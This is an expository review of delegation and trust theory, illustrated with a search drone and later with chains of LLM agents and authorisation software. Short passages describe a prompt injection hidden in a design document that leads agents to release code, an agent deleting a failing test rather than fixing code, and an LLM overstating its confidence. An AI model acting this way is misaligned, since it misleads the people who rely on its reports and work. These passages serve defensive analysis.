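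Choosing these limits is itself a design problem, because the coordinator has to predict where the parts of the task will interact without knowing how her contractors will carry them out. She may also set a limit that prevents the search from succeeding. This could happen if the only safe way into the gully is above 60 metres, because she doesn't have that information. The drone does, but it has been given only the height limit and not her information about the helicopter.

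## Helping beyond the request, conflict, trust and adjustable autonomy

If the only safe way into the gully lies above the drone's 60-metre limit, the drone can skip the gully, it can report the problem and wait, or it can climb anyway because the coordinator wants the walker found. Any of these could be an attempt to help the coordinator. Falcone and Castelfranchi sort such responses into levels by comparing what the client (here, the coordinator) delegated with what the contractor (the drone) takes on.

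### Six levels of help

Suppose the coordinator orders the drone to fly twelve parallel lines over the north slope because she wants usable pictures of the whole slope before dark. She then plans to have a volunteer look through the pictures for warm spots so that she can send a team to them. The order is the same in every row of the table.

| Level of help | What the drone does | Which of the coordinator's goals it serves |
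|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Flies the twelve lines and returns with the pictures | The result she asked for, by the method she asked for |
| Sub-help | Photographs only the lower half of the slope | Part of the result |
| Over-help | Flies the twelve lines, then also marks the warm spots | The result and the next step of her plan |
| Critical help | Follows the contours of the slope, because wind makes the straight lines unsafe, and photographs all of it | The result, by a different method |
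| Critical over-help | Follows the contours and marks the warm spots | The result and the next step, by a different method |
| Hyper-critical help | Leaves the slope to warn volunteers who are walking towards a rockfall | A goal she has but did not consider when she gave the order |

Five of these levels come from the 1999 paper. The other, sub-help, is on the list in Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2000 paper on conflicts between client and contractor.

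In critical help, the contractor keeps the result g but replaces the action α. In over-help, it keeps both and adds to them. In hyper-critical help, it gives up α and at least part of g to serve another of the client's interests. The drone that leaves the search to map a rockfall because it ranks mapping above finding the walker shows goal autonomy, since the map is its own goal. From the road, this looks like hyper-critical help at first, because the drone stops searching in both cases.

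A contractor needs to know more about the client to give the deeper kinds of help. The drone can give literal help knowing only the order. To give critical help, it must also know why the coordinator wants the lines flown, so that it can tell whether another route would do as well. Over-help requires some knowledge of her plan. To give hyper-critical help, the drone must know her wider interests and judge that one of them outweighs the order.

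The level of help also depends on how open the order was. If the coordinator had said only "search the slope", she would have left the route to the drone, so following the contours would be literal help. A client can therefore avoid many disputes about critical help by ordering a result and leaving the method open.

Falcone and Castelfranchi want contractors to be able to give more than literal help because clients have limited knowledge of the work and of the contractor. The coordinator may order something impossible, useless or harmful to her other goals. She may also order something reasonable when the drone knows a better way. A drone that gave only literal help would still try to carry out these orders as given.

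### Collaborative conflicts

A drone that follows the contours to help the coordinator still goes against her goal that it fly the twelve lines. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a *collaborative conflict*. They exclude conflicts caused by misunderstanding or by the contractor's own interests.

Most collaborative conflicts end quickly because the contractor means well and the client has *entitled* it to take the initiative. A client entitles a contractor to take an action when they have common knowledge that the client is committed not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. The coordinator can entitle the drone explicitly, by telling it that it may change its route but may not leave the slope, or implicitly, by accepting such changes search after search. Implicit entitlement is easy to get wrong because the drone's record of past searches would look the same whether she accepted the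 changes or never noticed them and so committed herself to nothing.

More serious conflicts arise when the client has a reason to object, such as a *lack of coordination*. Suppose the drone finishes early and also flies over the south slope, where volunteers stop every few minutes to listen for a shout. Its noise keeps them from hearing one. If the drone photographs the lake instead, it repeats the boat crew's work and uses up power that the coordinator needed for the evening. Extra help can interfere with the rest of the plan or waste resources, and a contractor who knows only one part of the plan can't easily foresee either.

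The client and contractor may also *disagree about results*. The drone predicts that its contour route will show the whole slope, but the coordinator knows that trees hide the ground from that angle, so she thinks the route will miss the places where an injured person would shelter. Neither has overstepped their role, and they can settle the disagreement by comparing their information if the drone proposes its route before flying it.

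In the remaining kind of conflict, the contractor goes beyond what its *role* permits. Suppose the drone finds a warm shape and orders two volunteers to walk to it. The order may be a good one, but only the coordinator may direct the volunteers. If they start taking orders from the drone too, she no longer knows where her teams are. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that their plan-based analysis doesn't cover this kind of conflict, because it involves power, rank and role. An organisation has to set rules for who may direct whom, since the drone can't work this out from the coordinator's plan.

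They also concede that the better a contractor is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something different from what the client expected. The unexpected result may be better than the one ordered, but other people have often arranged their work around the expected one, so surprises cause more trouble when many parts of a plan depend on each other. Coactive design treats predictability as a requirement for the same reason.

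A contractor can reduce this problem by proposing a change instead of making it. That works at the roadside, where the coordinator can answer. But the drone may have no signal behind the ridge, so she has to decide beforehand which changes it may make without asking.

### Adjustable social autonomy

Clients and contractors can also change the terms of a delegation while the work is under way. In their 2001 theory of *adjustable social autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that either party may do this and may increase or decrease the contractor's autonomy. In the search, changes along the theory's four dimensions might look like this ("strength" refers to weak and strict delegation):

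| Dimension | More autonomy for the drone | Less autonomy for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | The coordinator replaces the twelve lines with "search the slope" | The drone asks for exact lines because it can't tell which ground the teams have covered |
| Renegotiation | The coordinator lets the drone object to an order and ask for another | With an hour of daylight left, she tells it to stop querying orders |
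| Checking | The drone starts to look for gaps in its own pictures and sends her only a summary | The drone asks a person to look at a shape that it can't identify |
| Strength | Its agreement with her ends, so the forest service's drone returns to its fire patrol, and she uses whatever pictures it posts | She gets the forest service to agree that its drone will cover the slope at four o'clock |

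On a single levels-of-automation scale, most of these changes would be steps up or down. With four dimensions, a client can tighten control on one while loosening it on another. For example, the coordinator might allow more freedom over the route while starting to examine every picture.

According to the theory, the client adjusts the contractor's autonomy after a crisis of trust, such as when the coordinator discovers that the drone marked a fog-bound gully as searched. The contractor adjusts its own autonomy when it disagrees with how much the client trusts it, because it is more or less confident than the client in itself or in the circumstances. For example, a drone may detect that it has lost a sensor and can no longer do everything the coordinator expected when giving the open order.

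The two kinds of change by the contractor carry different risks. A drone that wrongly gives up autonomy asks the coordinator an unnecessary question, but one that wrongly takes more has overrated itself, which is when she most needs to be consulted. A cautious designer could let the contractor narrow its autonomy freely but widen it only where the client has entitled it to. Falcone and Castelfranchi offered only preliminary suggestions about protocols for such changes.

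### The degree of trust

For a client to adjust a delegation sensibly, it needs some way to judge how far to trust the contractor. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS*, described trust as a bet and proposed a number, the *degree of trust*, as the basis for a rational decision to delegate. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact.)

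The number comes from the client's beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2000 version starts with the beliefs behind weak delegation, chiefly that the contractor can and will do the task. If the contractor has a mind, the client must also believe that the contractor will not change its mind and is confident of its own ability. They add that it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust himself.

The formula condenses these beliefs into three factors:

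degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of a belief held by the client. *Opportunity* concerns outside conditions, *ability* concerns the contractor's competence, and *willingness* concerns whether the contractor will do the task. Willingness is itself the product of the belief that the contractor intends to act and the belief that it will persist.

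Suppose the coordinator sees a 0.8 chance that fog will stay off the north slope and a 0.9 chance that the drone can photograph the slope properly. The drone has accepted the task, so she takes its intention as certain, but she gives that intention only a 0.9 chance of persisting because the drone might return early to save its battery. Her degree of trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648.

Whether that is enough depends on what she could gain or lose. Suppose good pictures before dark are worth 100 to her, and failure is worth −50 because by then it will be too late to send anyone else. Moving volunteers from the south slope to search the north one would be worth 55 on average. She could also delegate the flight and check the first pictures at half past three. Checking would take attention she values at 5, but if the search was going badly, she could still send volunteers and end up with 20.

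| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without checking | 0.648 × 100 − 0.352 × 50 | 47.2 |
| Send volunteers | Her estimate | 55 |
| Delegate and check early | 0.648 × 100 + 0.352 × 20 − 5 | 66.8 |

She should delegate and check. If she had no time to check, she should send volunteers, because unchecked delegation would be better only if the drone's chance of success exceeded 0.7. A simpler rule in the 2000 paper is to delegate when the expected gain from success exceeds the risk in case of failure. By that rule she would delegate unchecked, because 64.8 is much more than 17.6. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that the full equation must also include the alternatives, and including them here reverses the answer.

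They add a limit that applies regardless of expected value. A client may find some possible damage intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the benefit. For this reason, the coordinator might refuse to let the drone fly near a rescue helicopter.

Checking on a contractor can also help the client with later delegations, by teaching it about the contractor. Burnett, Norman and Sycara's *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* studies groups whose members come and go so fast that nobody builds up a record. A cautious client in such a group delegates to no one, so it learns nothing about anyone, and delegation can stop across the whole group. In the paper's model, the client can pay for the result, pay to watch how much effort the contractor makes, or rely on the contractor's concern for its reputation, and it compares these options with not delegating. To decide whether watching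 is worth the cost, the client imagines one good and one bad observation and recalculates what its next delegation would be worth after each.

This estimate overstates the value of monitoring. It counts a good observation as valuable because it raises the client's expectations, even if the client would have delegated to the same contractor anyway. An observation is useful only if it could change what the client does.

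### Trust in one respect but not another

An open order requires a lot of trust, because the client must believe that the contractor can find a plan, choose between plans, persist, get what it needs and check its own work. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a client that keeps the planning, discretion or checking for itself does so because it trusts only some of these capacities.

The coordinator can show this in the formula by splitting ability into parts. Finding out whether the walker is on the slope requires planning a good route, flying it and reading the pictures correctly. Suppose the coordinator rates the drone at 0.6 for planning, 0.95 for flying and 0.7 for reading pictures, and herself at 0.9 for planning and 0.95 for reading pictures.

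| Arrangement | Planning | Flying | Reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open order, drone reads the pictures | Drone, 0.6 | Drone, 0.95 | Drone, 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Closed order, drone reads the pictures | Coordinator, 0.9 | Drone, 0.95 | Drone, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Closed order, coordinator reads them | Coordinator, 0.9 | Drone, 0.95 | Coordinator, 0.95 | 0.81 |

She gives the drone a closed order because she doubts its planning, and she keeps the checking because she doubts its reading of pictures. For the gully behind the ridge, the planning scores might be 0.8 for the drone, which can sense the wind there, and 0.4 for her. The best choice would then be to give an open order and keep the checking, at 0.72.

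This is close to the comparison strategy from function allocation, since it gives each part of the work to whichever party does it better. But the coordinator compares herself with this drone on this slope, and can change the division when the fog comes in. She also faces the difficulty Price saw in 1985, which is that nobody has reliable numbers to put in the table. The product also doesn't include the time that reading the pictures takes from her other teams.

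Castelfranchi and Falcone used the composition of trust to answer the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that "trust" added nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond a calculation of risk. They agreed that the word would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability. But the same probability can call for different responses. Suppose a capable drone on a foggy day rates 0.9 for ability and 0.7 for opportunity, while a mediocre drone on a clear day rates 0.7 for ability and 0.9 for opportunity. Multiplying the ratings gives 0.63 for both, but the coordinator would wait for the fog to lift before sending the capable drone and would draw the route herself for the mediocre one.

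The argument shows that a client needs to know what could cause a failure in order to prevent it. Williamson could accept this and reply that, once the client has done what it can, it needs only the resulting probability to make the decision. Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that people may decide differently when the total risk is the same but its sources differ. They support this psychological claim with examples rather than data.

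A simulation gave their approach some support. *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2005) compared clients who chose contractors at random, clients who went by past performance, and clients who modelled each contractor's ability and motivation and the effect of the environment. The last group did best. This would be expected when those factors determine success and the client can find out what they are. A client who knows only that a drone has completed seven out of ten searches may be unable to separate the drone's ability from the effect of the weather.

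The components also matter when a contractor passes work on. If the coordinator trusts her drone and it hands the upper slope to a second drone, Falcone and Castelfranchi say in *Transitivity in Trust* that she must also believe her drone is a good judge of other drones before she can trust the second one. Her drone's skill at the task makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Willingness is harder to carry over than competence, because it often depends on a particular relationship. A neighbour who would search all night for a friend may not do it for a stranger.

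### Does the product hold?

Multiplying the three factors gives the probability of success only if they are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone state this assumption just after describing influences that conflict with it. A capable contractor can create opportunities and deal with outside problems. For example, a drone that navigates well can wait for a gap in the fog, so its ability improves its opportunity.

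The coordinator's figures were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. If the failures never coincide, the chances of failure add up to 0.4, and the drone succeeds 60% of the time. If the other failures happen only in fog, when the search would have failed anyway, it succeeds 80% of the time. The same three figures are therefore compatible with any probability of success from 0.6 to 0.8, a range that includes the coordinator's break-even point of 0.7 for unchecked delegation. Their product, 0.648, is below that point, so she would not delegate, but this result depends partly on the assumption that the failures are independent.

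She can avoid the assumption by asking how likely success is in each situation. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) builds on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and similarly expresses trust as an expectation weighted by the client's beliefs. Suppose the drone never succeeds in fog but succeeds nine times in ten in clear weather, because most of its early returns and bad pictures happen in fog. With a 0.8 chance of clear weather, her trust is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and unchecked delegation is now worth 58, slightly more than sending volunteers. But she then has to estimate how the drone performs in each kind of weather, which takes more experience than forming three general impressions.

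A client's beliefs about an agent can also become linked as the client learns. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can do a task herself at some cost or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent, which may fail. The agent may be more or less able, and either honest or strategic. It first reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over time. The user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability start out independent, but one observation can move them in opposite directions.

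Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 0.5 chance of being able and, independently, a 0.5 chance of being honest. A task is within an able agent's powers 80% of the time and a less able agent's 40% of the time, and strategic agents always report high confidence. After a low report, the user knows that the agent is honest, but her belief that it is able falls to 0.25. After a high report, she puts honesty at 0.375 and ability at about 0.56. Multiplying these gives a 0.21 chance that the agent has both qualities, but the true figure is 0.25. Falcone and Castelfranchi count dishonesty as a failure of willingness, so multiplying the factors in their model can produce the same kind of error.

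A client who asks a contractor how able it is must also trust it to answer truthfully. Arghal and colleagues put a large language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In such a case, the contractor's apparent self-confidence is poor evidence of ability.

By 2010, Falcone and Castelfranchi had loosened the formula. They replaced the product with any function that rises when its components rise, and the client delegates when the result passes a threshold. They still called ability and willingness "quite independent" and left possible interference between the components out of the analysis. But they also wrote that being trusted can make a contractor more willing, and even more able, through pride, effort or study. If so, a client has to estimate how the contractor will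 behave once trusted, which may differ from how it behaves now. This applies much more to volunteers than to a drone, because being trusted doesn't motivate a drone to study or try harder.

The looser formula is easier to defend but less useful. A client can use it to rank contractors. But a score from an unspecified function is not a probability, so the client can't multiply it by gains and losses to compare delegating the work with doing it alone.

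### A ladder of trust

Human-factors researchers have tried to build trust into function allocation. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) build on Roth and colleagues' idea of a trade-space and propose that a team reallocate functions during a mission as its members' trust in each other changes. Each member moves its teammates up or down a "ladder of trust" according to a score. If the teammate best suited to a function has a low score, the team might prefer the next most suitable, provided that teammate would also keep within moral, ethical and legal limits.

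Baber and colleagues take their three components of trust from Lewis and Marsh rather than from Castelfranchi and Falcone. *Capability* means that a teammate can perform the function now, which includes being in the right place and not being busy. *Predictability* is the probability that it will complete the function. *Integrity* covers how it balances its own goals against the team's and whether it respects the mission's limits. Capability combines ability with part of opportunity, and integrity resembles willingness. Predictability differs from both because a teammate's chance of finishing depends on the other two. Integrity also allows for contractors with their own goals, which the 1999 theory of delegation left out.

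They illustrate the scheme with a simulated maze, which four agents explore by keeping one hand on the wall. Red squares are tokens that one agent, the collector, can pick up, but they trap the other agents until a teammate changes the squares' colour. The team wants to find the shortest route that lets everyone escape, which is easiest if they follow a leader. An agent may prefer to collect tokens or pass through gates.

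Baber and colleagues score each agent by converting coactive design's colours to numbers, from 3 for green down to 0 for red, and adding them across four functions: moving, helping, gathering tokens and communicating. As performers, the collector and a "neutral" agent both score 9, the leader 6 and the gate-user 5. These totals don't show what each agent is for, since only the collector can gather tokens and the neutral agent is far better at rescuing teammates. Adding scores lets strength in one function make up for complete inability in another. Castelfranchi and Falcone instead multiply the factors of trust, so a zero for any one makes the degree of trust zero, which suits a task that needs all of them.

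The closest link to the theory of delegation is the suggestion that agents could negotiate an allocation. The allocation would then be a "contract" between the agent that performs a function and the agents affected by it. This is broader than strict delegation, where only the client and contractor agree. In the valley, volunteers listening for shouts would have a say before the drone flew over them. Such agreements take time, however. In the maze, an agent can either move or send a message on its turn, and a message about a red square needs translating because the square means different things to different agents.

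Baber and colleagues report that the combined measure of trust rose and fell during the simulated missions, as they had assumed it would. They do not compare teams that reallocate roles based on trust with teams that keep fixed roles, so the simulation shows that the idea can be implemented in software, but not whether it helps teams get out of the maze sooner.

They also argue that if a person comes to rely too much on automated teammates and the mission fails, the whole team shares the accountability. Law and custom seldom hold a whole team accountable. A falling trust score could move authority over the gully from the drone to a volunteer during the search, but the coordinator would still be the one to explain to the walker's family why nobody had looked there.

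## Later accounts of delegation, from logic to AI agents

Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 definitions don't explain why the coordinator is responsible if the drone misses the walker. They defined delegation in terms of what the client and the contractor believe, want and intend. They wrote less about how a client hands over a task, what permission this gives the contractor, and who is responsible afterwards. Logicians worked on these gaps over the next decade, and computer scientists have returned to them now that AI agents delegate work to one another.

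### Delegation as an intention

Castelfranchi wrote one of the revisions in 2007 with Emiliano Lorini and two other colleagues. *Delegation and mental states* connects delegation to the client's intention that something be the case. For this purpose, the standard logical account of intention, by Cohen and Levesque, counted too many things as intended. Suppose somebody wants a sunny weekend and has decided to visit a shoe shop on Saturday. In every future this person prefers, the trip to the shop is followed by sunshine, so on the standard account the person intends the sunshine. The revision avoids this by adding the requirement that, to intend a result, an agent must believe that other agents will not bring it about by themselves.

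Let c be the coordinator, d the drone, and φ the statement that she has pictures of the north slope. *Pref* stands for what an agent wants, *Bel* for what it believes, and F for "at some time from now on". *Stit* is short for "sees to it that", so Stit(d, φ) means that the drone's choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". *Active delegation* is then:

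ActiveDel(c, d, φ) = Pref(c, F Stit(d, φ)) ∧ ¬Bel(c, φ) ∧ Bel(c, ¬Stit(all but c, F Stit(d, φ))) ∧ ¬Bel(c, F Stit(all but d, φ))

| Clause | In words |
|---|---|
| Pref(c, F Stit(d, φ)) | She wants the drone to get the pictures |
| ¬Bel(c, φ) | She doesn't believe that she already has them |
| Bel(c, ¬Stit(all but c, F Stit(d, φ))) | She believes that the drone won't get them unless she does something |
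| ¬Bel(c, F Stit(all but d, φ)) | She doesn't believe that the others will get them without the drone |

Because of the third clause, a coordinator who delegates actively also intends that the drone take the pictures. She thinks its action depends on her, so she has a reason to start planning how to bring it about. In *passive delegation*, she thinks the drone may well take the pictures whatever she does, as with the forest service's fire patrol. She then waits, without intending that the pictures be taken or that the drone take them.

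Passive delegation is looser than the weak delegation of 1998, which required the client to expect the contractor to succeed. She now only has to think success is possible, so a coordinator who is merely hopeful would qualify. Strict delegation is no longer a separate kind, because neither definition mentions an agreement or the contractor's beliefs. Lighting a flare to attract the drone is active delegation, and so is sending it a request. The contractor can be unaware of either active or passive delegation.

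### Delegation as a speech act

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, object that Castelfranchi and Falcone leave communication implicit when it is the heart of the matter. Philosophers use the term *speech act* for something a person does by saying something, such as promising or ordering, and they study the conditions under which each act succeeds. For a delegation that the contractor may refuse, Longin and Nguyen give six:

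- The client intends the contractor to perform the action so that some goal will be achieved.
- The client thinks it possible that the contractor will.
- The client intends to tell the contractor that it is relying on the action.
- The client intends to tell the contractor that it now has permission.
- The client has the authority to give that permission.
- Until then, the contractor was forbidden to perform the action.

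A car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car meets all six, since the mechanic had no right to take the engine apart before being asked. When the delegation is an order, it creates an obligation instead of a permission. If a company president sends an employee to represent the firm at a press meeting, the employee isn't free to decline.

On this view the coordinator relied on the forest service's drone but never delegated anything to it, because reliance is only one part of delegation. The last condition is hard to accept, because it means that asking a contractor to do something it was already free to do doesn't count as delegation. If the drone has standing permission to fly over the north slope, the coordinator can't delegate today's flight to it by request, though she could by an order.

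The formal version also has a gap, because it requires the client to speak with the intention of being understood but doesn't require the contractor to hear. An order that never reaches the drone behind the ridge still satisfies every condition, so even under this version a contractor can be unaware of the delegation.

### Responsibility after delegation

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, start from responsibility. They write S(x, A) when agent x is responsible for achieving a state of affairs A, and T(x, α) when x is responsible for the execution of an action α, whoever carries it out. If the coordinator gets the drone to take on α, then S(c, T(d, α)) holds, meaning that she is responsible for the drone's being responsible. Two things follow:

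- S(c, T(d, α)) → T(d, α): the drone is responsible for the action.
- S(c, T(d, α)) → T(c, α): so is the coordinator.

The second rule is the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person. Norman and Reed describe delegation as a transfer of responsibility, but under these rules the client remains responsible for everything the contractor becomes responsible for. An agent that has been delegated a task can delegate it in turn, and the rule applies again each time.

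Norman and Reed add time to the logic to find out how far responsibility should extend. In their example, a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and kills his family. Under one possible rule, the consultant is responsible for making the killing possible, which resembles negligence. A stronger rule could make the consultant responsible for the killing itself. They reject the stronger rule for most societies, since courts would hardly convict the consultant of murder. The same distinction separates an operator who gives an AI agent more access than it needs from one who tells it to do damage.

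Norman and Reed also depart from Castelfranchi and Falcone by separating actions from states. Castelfranchi and Falcone held that a client always delegates an action and a result together. Under Norman and Reed's account, a drone that returns from the fog with useless pictures has done what it was responsible for if the coordinator delegated only the flight, but not if she delegated the state of having usable pictures. Always pairing the two is probably closer to what clients want, but Norman and Reed's notation makes it easier to say exactly what the contractor took on.

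In their account, the client delegates by issuing an instruction, and the contractor has to form and follow a strategy for satisfying it. It isn't delegation if a drone happens to photograph the slope on its fire patrol. Their logic is limited to successful action, so T(d, α) can be true only if α gets done. Under the two rules, the coordinator is responsible for pictures that the drone took, but the rules alone don't determine who is responsible for a search that she ordered and the drone never made.

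### Setting the terms for AI agents

An AI agent in the current sense is software built around a large language model that plans a task and acts through tools such as email, databases and code repositories. It can also hand parts of the task to other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind cite the 1998 theory to support their view that delegation is more than dividing a task. They define it as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles and intent clear, and establishes trust.

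They list eleven properties of a task that bear on how a client should delegate it. Four of them do most of the work:

| Property | What the client should ask | How the answer changes the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How hard is it to check the result? | Software can check a mathematical proof, so the client needs little trust. Open-ended research needs a trusted contractor or expensive supervision |
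| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effects? | An agent may draft an email freely, but sending it calls for tighter limits |
| Criticality | How bad would failure be? | In medicine or critical infrastructure, the agent gets narrow access for one task, sometimes only after a person approves |
| Subjectivity | Is success a matter of taste? | Somebody who wants a striking logo has to look at attempts and give feedback |

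A client needs to consider together how easy a task is to verify and whether it can be undone. The client can easily check whether an agent has deleted the right database, but if the agent deleted the wrong one, the check comes too late. Checks on irreversible tasks therefore need to happen before the agent acts.

Castelfranchi and Falcone assumed that the contractor wants to help. Tomašev and colleagues also plan for contractors that steal data or return subtly corrupted results, and for clients that split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. The agents in their account therefore rely much less on goodwill and more on contracts, deposits and proofs.

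### Long chains

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They write that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI models, and that a model complies with anything that doesn't trigger a clear violation.

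This becomes more dangerous when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose a manager asks her assistant agent to clear out old customer records. The assistant tells a second agent to remove inactive accounts, and that agent tells a third to delete every account without a login for a year. Some of those customers are in a legal dispute with the firm, so it has to keep their files. Each instruction was a reasonable reading of the one before, and none looked harmful. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the original intent, independently of the others, the chance of preserving it through five handovers would be only about 77%.

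The proposed remedy is to add friction by having an agent recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then check with its client or a person. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive too many such questions will start approving requests without reading them, so they want agents to ask more when the stakes or the uncertainty is high. The rule is sensible, but the agent has to notice the ambiguity first, and the third agent in the example had no information about the dispute.

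Several other mechanisms deal with checking and liability along the chain.

*Contract-first decomposition* means that a client delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the client divides the work further until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated test. This works well for much of programming. It works less well when quality depends on how the parts fit together. For example, having different agents draw the letters of a logo doesn't make the logo easier to judge. Pieces that pass their own tests may also fail when combined, as when the drone's climb and the helicopter's route were each safe alone but not together.

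*Attestation* is used when agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and A has no dealings with C. B checks C's work and signs a report on it, and A then checks B's own work and the report. The cryptographic signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody altered it, but not that B checked C's work carefully. A therefore has to trust B as a judge of other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify B's methods of checking.

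Liability goes back up the same chain. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B then claims from C. B can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor; Norman and Reed's second rule also implies this. Very long chains would have *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority.

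An agent can accept liability only in a limited sense, because it owns nothing and no court can punish it. The proposal partly addresses this by having contractors deposit money before they start, which they lose if a challenge to their work succeeds, but someone still has to supply the deposit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent cryptographically to a human owner, with limits on what it may do. In the paper's example, an agent belonging to Alice may make trades of up to $50,000 during one calendar year. An injured party could then pursue the owner, but the owner may be no more able than the victim to explain what the agent did.

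*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal, and its authors ran no experiments. They argue that current methods of delegation would probably fail in large open markets of agents, but they don't compare those methods with their own or measure the overhead of bidding, signing and checking. They expect this overhead to be too high for some work, and suggest that clients skip the procedure for short, routine tasks with little at stake.

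### Limits that software can enforce

A client can tell an agent in plain language to leave the budget files alone, but the agent may misread the instruction or disregard it because of something it reads in a document. *Authorisation* software instead sits between the agent and the files and blocks any request that its rules don't allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes implicit delegation, where a system infers the agent's authority from an instruction or a session, from explicit delegation, which leaves a record such as a token or a policy decision. Only explicit delegation gives an auditor something definite to inspect.

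Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a relation that the software checks each time an agent tries to act. They work at a Huawei research centre in Germany, and describe their framework as a complement to that of Tomašev and colleagues, who study the decision to delegate. Ibrahim and Li want to enforce the decision once a client has made it. Besides full delegation without limits, and group delegation, which needs approval from several people, they define four kinds:

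- *Scoped* delegation covers only some of the client's files or actions.
- *Conditional* delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as when the agent is running inside the company's network.
- *Temporal* delegation expires at a set time.
- *Depth-bounded* delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. A limit of zero forbids it altogether.

Norman and Reed had already written the zero limit into their logic, as an extra clause in the client's instruction. They added it for cases like that of a manager who gives a report to the best writer on the team and doesn't want that writer to hand it to somebody else.

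Ibrahim and Li illustrate the framework with a team of coding agents:

1. Alice, a developer, can read her project's design documents and change its code. She delegates to an agent called Planner until a fixed time.
2. Planner opens a session, which places it within the web-development department's resources.
3. Planner delegates the reading of documents to an agent called DocReader.
4. It separately delegates changes to the code to an agent called Copilot.
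5. When DocReader asks for a design document, the software looks for a person who may read it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to DocReader, and an active session in the right department. It finds all three and allows the request.

If Alice's delegation expires, the chain breaks and all three agents lose the access that depended on it. Somebody might also hide an instruction in the design document to push the project's code to the live website. This *prompt injection* may well influence what DocReader tries to do, but DocReader holds a delegation only for reading documents, so the software blocks any attempt it makes to reach the code.

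Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their rules, no agent can obtain a permission unless a person holds it and both the chain and the session are valid. But the basic rules don't record which of a person's permissions each link was meant to pass on. Alice, for example, may read documents and change code. If the documents and the code are in the same department, DocReader could meet the basic requirements for both permissions. The designer has to prevent this by attaching a condition to DocReader's delegation or putting the code in a separate scope. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower scope depends on the domain. They leave limits on depth out of the core model but explain how to add them.

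They also measured the delay. In the largest test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks were slow. These results show that the rules are fast enough to use, but because the records were synthetic, they do not show how often the rules would stop a real agent from doing harm. The protection also depends on every request going through the software, because the rules do not apply to an agent that finds another way to reach the code.

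### What permissions leave out

Suppose the hidden instruction makes DocReader report to Planner that the design calls for an immediate release, rather than try to access the code itself. Planner accepts the report and asks Copilot to push the code, which Copilot has permission to do. Every step is authorised and a valid chain leads back to Alice, who did not want the release. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes this type of failure, in which an attacker manipulates the information that triggers an action without having to break into the agent. It can also happen with a person in the loop, if the agent presents the action as urgent and the person approves it without much thought.

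Even without an attacker, an agent that may edit code and tests could delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) formally separates violations of authority from bad choices within it. An agent violates its authority if it does something its client didn't allow. If it stays within its authority but chooses badly, the client suffers a loss, measured against the best behaviour that the authority allowed. Permissions can prevent violations, but they can't rank the remaining choices, which are left to the agent's discretion. The loss is hard to measure outside a test setting, because somebody has to know what the best permitted choice would have been.

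Permissions limit what an agent may do in a delegated task, but they don't require it to achieve the result. An agent that does nothing stays within its permissions, and so does a drone that returns after photographing only half the slope. To require the result, the client needs an obligation and a way to check whether the contractor met it, which is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

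Narrower permissions prevent some bad choices, but they also rule out some good ones. The coordinator's 60-metre limit kept the drone away from the helicopter but also out of the gully. A company that lets Copilot edit only one file will prevent a good deal of damage, but Copilot won't be able to fix a bug whose cause is in another file.

Making an agent's work reversible partly solves this problem. Alice can let Copilot change anything in a separate copy of the project, but keep the authority to merge that copy into the live version that customers use. Copilot then has wide discretion over work that she can throw away. This protects her only if she reviews the changes carefully, and she is likely to read a smaller share of them as agents write more.

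## Mathematical models and simulations of who should do what

Alice can't easily tell how many changes she will have time to review once her agents are at work. Cockpit designers have the same difficulty with a pilot who must monitor an autopilot. They can model a proposed division of work to calculate what each party would have to do and when.

### Five requirements for any division

*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) reviews the problems that earlier allocations caused and derives five requirements for teams of people and machines. An *agent* here is any member of the team, human or automated.

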